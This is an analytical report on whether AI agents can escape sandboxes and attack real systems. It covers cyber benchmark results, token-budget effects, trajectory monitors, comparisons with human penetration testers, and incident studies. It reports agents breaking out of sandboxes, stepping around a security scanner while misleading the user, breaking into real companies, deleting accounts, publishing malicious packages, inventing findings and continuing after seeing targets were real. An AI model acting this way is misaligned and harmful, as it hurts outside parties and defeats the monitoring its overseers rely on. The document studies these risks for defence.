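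FrontierCyber, a set of tests by the security company Irregular, comes closest so far to testing this. It uses real software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no predefined routes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had success rates of 63 percent on easy challenges, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 14, 15 and 17 percent. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, elite. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty ratings are only approximate.

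These results are good evidence that agents can find their own way into real systems when nobody has prepared a route. They do not show how often the route was new, because an agent can complete some of the challenges by exploiting a known flaw. Breaking down the successes by whether the flaw was already public would come much closer to showing this.

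## What longer runs and larger budgets add

Finding an unlisted way out of a sandbox usually takes many attempts. OpenAI's agents probed the package service on and off for weeks, and Mythos Preview rarely got around its network restrictions in training. An operator therefore needs to know both how capable an agent is and how long it will keep working. A longer run gives the agent more attempts and more knowledge of its surroundings. It also lets the agent reach a forbidden result through steps that each look harmless.

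People who consider agents a new kind of adversary count an agent's persistence among its main differences from a script. Security engineers can reply that operators decide how long an agent runs, and that a long attack gives defenders more time to notice it.

### Why repetition helps an agent more than a script

The calculation for 1,200 agents also applies to a single attacker that makes 1,200 independent attempts. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of success, at least one will succeed about 70 percent of the time.

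Running a script 1,200 times against the same machine is barely more likely to succeed than running it once, because the attempts are not independent. If the first attempt failed because the machine had a different version of the software, the rest will fail too. Repetition helps mainly when the script is run against new machines. A script that works on one in 1,000 machines has about a 70 percent chance of getting into at least one of 1,200 chosen at random, but its chance against any particular machine stays at one in 1,000.

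An agent can vary its attempts against a single machine and remember which ones failed. Suppose only one of 1,000 possible approaches works. An agent that picks at random each time needs 1,000 attempts on average and has a 63 percent chance of succeeding within the first 1,000. An agent that never repeats a failed approach needs about 500 on average and is certain to succeed by the thousandth. It needs far fewer if each failure also rules out other approaches.

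The 70 percent figure can also exaggerate what an agent gains from repeated attempts. Suppose one system in ten has an opening that the agent finds once in 100 attempts, and the other nine have no opening it can find. A single attempt on a randomly chosen system still succeeds one time in 1,000. But the chance that at least one of 1,200 attempts on that system succeeds is only about 10 percent, because more attempts don't help against nine systems in ten.

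Some evidence suggests that real tasks divide in this way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. However, METR normally runs an agent only six times on each task. An agent with a one in 100 chance of success would fail all six runs 94 percent of the time, so a test with this few runs can't show whether an escape is impossible or just rare.

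### How researchers measure time horizons

Researchers usually describe the length of task an agent can manage by its time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the agent completes tasks of that length at a stated success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon.

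A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Breaking through several barriers in a row is often like this too.

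AISI applies the method to cybersecurity tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. It allows 2.5 million tokens per task and reports the horizon at 80 percent reliability, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, which take experts eight to twelve hours, so AISI could no longer tell how long a task would have to be before the model became unreliable.

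Other groups have found similarly fast growth. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested models with the help of ten security professionals. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR found models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

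| Estimate | Type of task | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cybersecurity | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, for models since 2024 | Offensive cybersecurity | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Mostly software | 3.6 months | 10 times |

### What a larger token budget buys

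An agent's horizon also depends on its token budget. In March 2026 AISI and Irregular retested models with far larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Marchand and colleagues found a roughly similar pattern in their container tests.

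AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so the next five points would take another 50 million tokens. Still, AISI's runs with the 50-million limit cost only about $10 on average, and none reached $60.

The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not do these tasks. Older models gained much less from a larger budget, and AISI says many earlier models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. But AISI could not say precisely how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the software around them, which helped them keep track of long runs.

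In July AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' 80 percent horizon from roughly two hours to 14. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the horizon also grew about 60 percent faster across the past year's models when measured with the larger budget. Growth that much faster would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months.

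An operator can spend the same token budget on many short runs, which give more independent attempts, or on one long run, which lets the agent use what it has learned. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise nearly in proportion to the human time a task takes, so a 20-hour task needs roughly 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. If a task needs at least 30 million tokens, forty runs of 2.5 million will all fail, although together they use 100 million.

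This suggests that an operator could limit a single agent by keeping its runs short, but a group of agents can get around a token limit by storing its progress where the next agent will find it. In the July incident at OpenAI, agents whose budgets were running out left their notes for others on the message board.

Larger budgets don't help with everything. On a set of health questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget, and METR's results suggest that the gains may not continue for all software tasks. AISI thinks more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. An agent trying to escape often can, because it can test whether a connection to the outside works. Escaping containment is therefore probably one of the tasks where a larger budget helps most.

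### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

To test longer attacks, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network in which the attacker already has a foothold and must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, with 100 million tokens per attempt, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Performance was still improving when the token budget ran out.

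Over 32 steps, an agent that recovers from a few more of its mistakes can finish twice as often. If every step were independent and equally hard, an agent that succeeded at each step about 96.3 percent of the time would finish 30 percent of its attempts, while one that succeeded 98.4 percent of the time would finish 60 percent.

By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before.

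Models released later in the year did better. When Irregular tested whether models could carry out an attack from start to finish and recover from failures along the way, the average success rate was 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. In December, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved a much better defended range in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

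Models that anyone can download are also improving at long attacks. In July AISI found that one such model matched Opus 4.6 on short cybersecurity tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on AISI's ranges, which put it four to seven months behind the best models. Downloadable models may lag somewhat more on sustained attacks than on isolated skills, but the delay is short, and whoever downloads the model decides how long it runs.

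### OpenAI's long-running model

Most of these results come from agents that testers told to attack something. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that escaped containment while doing ordinary research. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

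During limited use inside OpenAI, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public code-hosting site. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models found no weakness and gave up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the model's method and used it in their own entries.

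This agent got out because it kept trying, but persistence may not have been the only cause, since the new model was presumably also better at finding weaknesses than its predecessors. OpenAI could have tested whether persistence was enough by giving an older model the same hour and prompting it to continue whenever it gave up. OpenAI also doesn't report how often runs of this length end in an escape.

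OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs. An agent's scope is often set only by text in its instructions, so that limit can weaken during a long run, while a network block does not. When OpenAI trained the model to remember better, the model kept to its intended behavior for longer.

The July incident provides evidence from many more runs. OpenAI varied the agents' reasoning effort in those tests, in some cases going far beyond what its products allow, and found that message-board use rose with it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between message-board use and tokens used, because agents stuck on hard tasks tend to use more tokens anyway. It doesn't establish whether the extra reasoning gave agents better ideas or just more time to find the board.

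### Judging actions and judging trajectories

Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking what the rules forbid and requiring a person's approval for anything sensitive. OpenAI found that this was no longer enough for its long-running model, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. In one case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to recover them. A security scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then took several steps to get around the scanner, and told its user that this was their purpose.

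Suppose about one run in 10,000 is an escape attempt, and a certain kind of odd step is twice as likely in those runs as in ordinary ones. One odd step raises the odds of an escape attempt only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, so a monitor that considers each step separately will rightly let it pass. But if the steps are independent, fifteen of them multiply the odds by 2^15, or 32,768, making an escape attempt about three times as likely as an ordinary run. A monitor can detect this only if it keeps track of earlier steps.

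Real steps are less independent than this. An honest agent with a broken network connection may also do fifteen odd things in a row, so a trajectory monitor will raise some false alarms. OpenAI's monitor can pause a session and ask the user to review it, and the user can then let the work continue.

OpenAI paused the model's use while it built this monitor, then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That category was fairly broad, since it included a run in which the model tried, unsuccessfully and for no good reason, to get into other employees' machines. A replay is also only a rough test of a monitor, because the model may not repeat its earlier misbehavior.

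OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access. The next day it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in had happened during research tests, but most of OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding work. By September, OpenAI listed monitoring of full trajectories, including the model's reasoning, among its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra.

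### Whether a long run also helps the defender

AISI's 32-step range had no active defenders and few of the security tools a real company might have, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The completion rates therefore don't measure how well the same models would do against a defended network. They may be a better guide to how the models would do against sandboxes, because several laboratories were not watching their own sandboxes closely in 2026.

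If somebody is watching, more attempts also mean more chances of discovery. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of alerting a defender who ends the run. Even with unlimited attempts, the agent gets out before the defender stops it only about 9 percent of the time (0.1 / (0.1 + 1)). Without a defender, it would almost certainly succeed eventually. If the chance of an alert falls to 0.1 percent, the agent gets out half the time. With an active defender, the length of the run matters less than how likely each attempt is to raise an alert compared with how likely it is to succeed.

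This assumes that an alert comes early and ends the run. OpenAI's responders let the tests continue after the 27 June alert, and AISI's alert came three days after its agents' unsanctioned activity began.

OpenAI believes that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the incident, so the monitoring might do less well against unfamiliar behavior. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real threat within another 30. That allows up to an hour between detection and a pause, about as long as the NanoGPT agent needed to get out. A longer attack would leave more time to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run through AISI's hardened range took 5 hours and 18 minutes with no security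 team watching, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

### How far to trust the horizon figures

Horizon figures depend heavily on which tasks researchers choose and how they score them. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in June, the result depended on how it treated cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the 50 percent horizon as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is well outside the range that METR considers reliable. Neither figure is quite right for containment, because the lower one excludes the rule-breaking that a sandbox has to withstand, and the higher one includes cheating that wouldn't necessarily help a model escape.

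The data are weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for recent models. When METR (2026) enlarged its test in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. AISI has only six tasks that long and few human completion times for them.

The growth trend is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. AISI's 4.7-month estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model it left out.

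Equal increases in the horizon may still represent unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If this is right, recent doublings, which involve tasks of many hours, represent more progress than earlier ones.

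### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies directly measures how much a longer run adds to the chance of escape. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same sandbox and 100 million tokens as a single long run, as forty separate runs, and as forty runs that can pass notes to one another. If the model escaped as often in the separate runs as in the long run, duration would add little beyond extra attempts. If it escaped less often in the separate runs but passing notes made up the difference, the main advantage of a long run would be accumulated knowledge, and operators might gain more from clearing shared storage than from shortening runs.

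Half the trials in each group should also have a defender who can end them. If escapes in those trials kept rising with the budget, duration itself would be a serious problem. If they leveled off, as in the calculation above, operators could allow long runs provided someone could stop them.

Reliably distinguishing a 5 percent escape rate from a 10 percent one would take about 430 trials in each group. At the prices AISI paid for its budget study, each group would cost between $4,000 and $50,000, depending on how many tokens the agents used. The defended network would probably be harder to provide, though AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

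## How agents compare with human penetration testers

An agent that adapts for hours resembles a person more than a script, because skilled penetration testers also read error messages, write their own tools and try another route when one fails. A skeptic can therefore argue that an agent is only a cheaper tester, and that an operator who has defended a system against good human testers has little new to fear. Diana Kelley of Noma Security takes a similar view in Security Boulevard's *For $18 an Hour Stanford’s AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers* (2025), calling AI reasoning "a logical progression" of the automation that testers have used for years.

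### Ten professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., December 2025) reports the most realistic head-to-head comparison. Ten professionals and several agents attacked the same university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. Some agents ran in existing harnesses. Two others ran in ARTEMIS, a harness the researchers had built, in which one agent directs others and a separate module checks each finding before submitting it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

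The score rewarded severe flaws and technically difficult attacks.

| Tester | Flaws reported | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Average of the ten professionals | 7.1 | 6.9 | 61.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |

When run with several models, ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, though it would have come third if ranked by number of valid findings. The winner had studied the network from outside before the test began.

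The harness mattered a great deal, since GPT-5 scored only 19.4 in a third harness, CyAgent. Another system, Incalmo, which follows a rigid plan of tasks, stalled early and found nothing. Yet *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a laboratory evaluation in which Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 environments. The two tests differed in other ways, but the contrast is what one would expect from a fixed plan, which works well until the network differs from what the planner expected.

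The agents raised many more false alarms than the professionals. The two versions of ARTEMIS reported 22 flaws, of which 15 (68 percent) were real, while the professionals reported 71, of which 69 (97 percent) were real. In one case ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

The well-known figure of $18 an hour is for the weaker version of ARTEMIS, which beat five of the ten professionals but scored below their average. The stronger version, which beat nine, cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. Over ten hours of work, these rates come to about $30 per valid finding for the weaker version, $66 for the stronger one and $87 for the professionals. The agents' figures exclude the cost of building the harness, checking false alarms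 and paying the researcher who watched each agent throughout.

People did better when a flaw required a graphical interface. Eight of the ten testers found one serious flaw like this, while ARTEMIS missed it until the researchers gave it hints. The best testers also used a first success to get further in, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report a flaw and move on. ARTEMIS found all four of the missed flaws that the researchers chose for a follow-up test when it was given enough help, which suggests that it had more trouble noticing flaws than exploiting them.

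ARTEMIS could follow up several leads at once by running as many as eight sub-agents, while one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. Both versions of ARTEMIS also got into an old server that the human testers gave up on because modern browsers would not load its page.

Ten people are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The university's security staff also knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The models are more than a year old, so the study probably understates what agents can do now.

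### Contests and laboratory tests

Larger comparisons come from hacking contests, where the human side includes beginners as well as experts. In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box ran a three-day contest with 36 challenges. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that 120 teams used agents and 958 did not. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams with agents solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others, though the ratio fell to 1.69 among the top 5 percent. The best AI-assisted teams were three to four times faster. However, the only team to finish all 36 challenges was human, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

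The drop from 3.2 to 1.69 suggests that much of the overall advantage came from which teams brought agents. Strong teams without agents are also becoming harder to find. In Hack The Box's 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had at least one agent.

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* compares AI agents with an experienced professional who solved ten challenges based on real break-ins. Models from 2025 solved nine of them, at an expected cost of less than $10 per success. When the researchers gave the agents a whole domain to search instead of a single target, the agents solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

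The researchers also tried an agent on a real security incident. It took about 500 actions over an hour, stayed with the three leads they had given it, and found nothing. A human investigator then searched more widely and found the cause in about five minutes. The researchers concluded that AI keeps iterating on an approach when a human would change direction. The investigator had an advantage from watching the agent fail, but the agent was still slow to abandon a bad idea.

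An agent's failure to change course should give an operator little reassurance, because another run can partly make up for it. In three of the ten challenges, models succeeded in only 30 to 60 percent of runs. At a 30 percent success rate, at least one of five independent runs would succeed 83 percent of the time (1 - 0.7^5).

Agents also give expert skills to people who lack them. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, run for the research organization RAND, of 157 novices and technically experienced people, half of whom could use AI chatbots. Nearly all the participants failed the harder challenges, with or without a chatbot. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code later solved each of the same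 challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The participants were not penetration testers, so these results don't show that an agent can replace one. They do show how an agent differs from a script, which gives a novice an expert's skill only against targets the expert planned for.

The wider research literature is less favorable to agents. Markovic describes a review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026, which found that agents handle the individual stages of an attack well but often lose track of logins and routes between stages. In one benchmark in the review, the success rate for whole attacks was 31 percent. The review also found that agents often accept plausible output as proof that an action worked, as ARTEMIS did with the login page.

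### Newer models on real systems

More recent results suggest that agents are overcoming some of these weaknesses. In Irregular's tests on real systems in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 percent), compared with 34 (15 percent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had not found, including some in widely used software. But it was hardly better than Sol at tasks that involved evading detection, with a success rate of 52 percent compared with 51 percent.

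According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, neither model solved any of the seven elite challenges. So small a sample gives only limited evidence of what the models can't do. If the seven are a random sample of such challenges, a model that could solve 35 percent of them would still have about a 5 percent chance of failing all seven. Socket also reports that in a separate assessment led by OpenAI's experts, GPT-6 Astra developed a working exploit against a hardened operating system kernel in less than 12 hours.

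Irregular's percentages don't show how the model compares with a professional. *FrontierCyber* explains that Irregular's staff predict each challenge's difficulty from features such as the system's complexity and how closely others have already examined it, rather than by timing people. A "hard" challenge might therefore take a good tester a day or a month.

The AI Security Institute's hardened range tests an attack on a whole network. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the range's design had passed a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved the range in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

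The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises cyberattack fears after breaking UK security test* (2026) contrasts the fastest run, at just over five hours, with the five months that human experts spent designing the challenge. But designing a network is a different task from breaking into it, so this doesn't show how much faster the model is than a human attacker. A human team might also have done well under the same conditions, since the model faced no defenders and, as Thesis9 points out, had a head start from a setup error.

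Cost is easier to compare. Thesis9 puts the cost of the fastest run at about $50, which is less than a professional would charge for an hour at the rate above.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack, disclosed that November, in which Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, mainly with ordinary penetration-testing tools. The human attackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to exploitation, using stolen logins, and choosing which data to take. They got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security companies doing defensive tests.

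Claude's share of the work depends on whether work is measured by time or by importance. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People did only about 3 to 5 percent of the work by time in these examples, but they did a much larger share of the important work, since they decided whom to attack and whether to continue.

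The speed of the activity, at several operations per second, shows that no person was typing each request. Anthropic says it also proves that the agents were working autonomously, but an ordinary program can send requests that fast, and the attackers had written one that split the attack into tasks, tracked progress and moved the campaign from phase to phase. Some of what looks like an agent's persistence may therefore have come from conventional software.

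Claude made the same kinds of mistakes as ARTEMIS. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting logins that didn't work and important discoveries that turned out to be public information. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders can verify little of this account. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical details, such as internet addresses, that other companies could have checked against their own records. It could also see only what the attackers did with Claude, so it may have missed human work done elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious than Anthropic. In a passage quoted in *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks*, it describes at least one real incident as "semi-autonomous" and says that nobody had yet reported a fully autonomous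 attack from start to finish. That second statement is now out of date, because no human directed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

### What is left of the difference

The table below compares the four kinds of attacker. Entries marked M are based mainly on measurement, and those marked J mainly on judgment.

| | Script | Malware | Human tester | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Only alternatives its author wrote (J) | Through a remote operator or, rarely, a model (J) | Changes strategy when stuck (M) | Varies its attempts but can cling to a bad idea (M) |
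| Speed | Very fast (J) | Very fast, unless it has to wait for an operator (J) | Slower than agents in contests (M) | Best assisted teams 3 to 4 times faster than people (M) |
| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing (J) | Almost nothing (J) | About $60 an hour for another person (M) | $18 to $59 an hour in 2025 (M) |
| Endurance | Stops when its steps run out or fail (J) | Months if nobody finds it (J) | Usually a one- to two-week engagement (J) | At least 16 hours (M) |
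| Breadth of knowledge | What its author built in (J) | Mostly what its author built in (J) | Varies, with testers finding different flaws (M) | Very broad, but weak on graphical interfaces in 2025 (M) |
| Respect for scope | No understanding of scope (J) | No understanding of scope (J) | No breaches among ten professionals (M) | None in the same study, several elsewhere (M) |
| Accountability | Rests with its author or user (J) | Rests with its author or user (J) | Personal, through contract and law (J) | Rests with its developer or operator (J) |

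Most of the measurements come from one small study and a few contests, and newer models have probably made some of the results outdated. Anthropic reported that Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour of a June 2025 contest but only two more over the next two days. Agents have since become much better at making progress during long runs.

Human testers adapt too, and in 2025 they were often better at it than agents. Two differences matter more for containment. An operator can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, whereas a company that wants a thousand testers has to find and pay a thousand people. Human testers also have personal reasons to stay within scope. Agents' record of staying within scope is mixed. None left the permitted scope in the study by Lin and colleagues, but a researcher was watching and could have stopped them at any time. In the Wiz and Irregular tests,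 an agent that had exhausted its other approaches explored its own sandbox and found the answer in a database left exposed by a misconfiguration.

False alarms also matter less for an agent trying to escape than for one doing a penetration test. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) warns that some agents produce so many false alarms over repeated runs that further testing becomes impractical, because somebody has to check every report. An agent trying to escape a sandbox doesn't have to report its findings to anyone, so being wrong about a flaw usually loses it only one attempt. An agent that is poor at penetration testing may therefore still be hard to contain.

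### What a clean penetration test leaves untested

Even good human testers miss most of the flaws in a large system. The ten professionals found 49 different flaws in the university's network, most of them noticed by only one or two testers. On average, each tester found about 14 percent of the 49. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a sandbox has a flaw of this kind. If a typical tester finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 46 percent. Even if ten testers all find nothing, it is still about 18 percent.

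A sandbox is much smaller than a university network, so a tester could examine it more thoroughly. But the 49 flaws don't include any that all ten professionals missed.

Agents can also spend far more time in a sandbox than a human tester. A two-week engagement gives one person about 80 working hours, while 1,000 agent runs of 16 hours each total 16,000 hours. Most agents will spend that time on their assigned tasks, but if one in 100 spends its run looking for a way out, that adds up to 160 hours of probing, twice the tester's total. A sandbox that has withstood two weeks of human testing may therefore have been probed much less than it would be during a large training run.

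A tester's contract can also limit what the test finds. A tester hired by OpenAI would normally have had to stay within OpenAI's systems, and so could not have shown that there was a route from the package service to Hugging Face.

Researchers could test whether agents are only cheaper testers by giving professionals and agents identical copies of one sandbox and continuing until each group stopped finding new ways out. Most comparisons so far stop after a few hours or days, which favors whichever side is faster. If the professionals eventually found everything the agents did, the agents would be only cheaper testers, and operators could address the problem by buying more testing. More human testing would not be enough if the agents kept finding routes that no professional had found.

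Fifty professionals working for two weeks at $60 an hour would cost about $240,000, less than the value of the AI credits METR used in its six-day inquiry. Some copies of the sandbox should have active defenders, as Sperisen and colleagues recommend for future tests.

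## Whether an agent stops when it sees it is out of bounds

A script that reaches the wrong computer will attack it like any other, while a penetration tester has contractual and legal reasons to stop. An agent, unlike a script, can work out that it is out of bounds. If it then reliably stopped, its restraint would be a valuable layer of containment, because it would still protect outsiders after every barrier around the agent had failed.

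The best evidence on whether agents do stop comes from the 2026 tests in which they reached the open internet by accident.

### Seven runs on the open internet

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on 9 September 2026, covers four incidents. Three are break-ins that Anthropic had disclosed in July. Anthropic found the fourth in August, among transcripts that its first search had missed, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. In all four, the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. No prompt listed which systems were in scope. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

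| Model | Runs | How its reasoning described the target | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company that was part of the exercise | The company's server stopped responding, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Simulated, until late in the run | The agent recognized a real company and stopped |
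| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Part of the exercise | The token budget ran out |

Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. It downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account, while describing the users as real in its reasoning.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of them leaked a login, and Mythos 5 used it to enter a security company's database. Early in the run it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

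The research model lost its assigned target when the test machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It spent about 50,000 tokens examining whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a sealed copy. It then broke into a stranger's system and stopped only when it recognized the name of a real company.

The early version of Opus 4.6 was willing to stop, at least at first, but had no way to do so. It accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the run going. The agent tried to give up seven more times, and also broke into another organization's machine and read one person's private information.

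Only one run in seven ended because the agent saw that it was out of bounds, and by then it had already broken in, as Google's Gemini had. Stopping at that point limits the damage but doesn't prevent the intrusion.

### Rerunning a transcript with the evidence changed

To find out why the agents had acted as they did, Anthropic used a method called resampling. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, edit what the agent has just seen, and let the model continue many times. A second model counts how often the first model still takes the harmful action. If the rate changes when only one piece of evidence has changed, that evidence probably influenced the action. The main weakness is that everything before the cut stays the same, so the model may partly be continuing misbehavior from earlier in the transcript.

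The researchers cut the Mythos 5 transcript just before the model committed to publishing the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88 percent of continuations, up from about 11 percent. It still acted outside its sandbox about 45 percent of the time, with or without those signs. In one continuation, it noted that the site looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

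Only an unambiguous statement stopped Mythos 5. When the researchers added a line saying that the machine was live on the public internet and not a copy, the model never published the package there. In 22 percent of those continuations, it looked for a simulated site to publish on instead.

A reminder of the rules also worked, but only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of continuations when the last thing it had read was a reminder to touch only the systems named in its task. When it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40 percent. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely.

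Opus 4.7 responded instead to being told that access was forbidden. It already accepted that the company was real, so adding a record showing that the business was years old barely changed how often it acted on the company's site, from 69 percent of continuations to 67 percent. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading rather than changing or attacking anything. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero.

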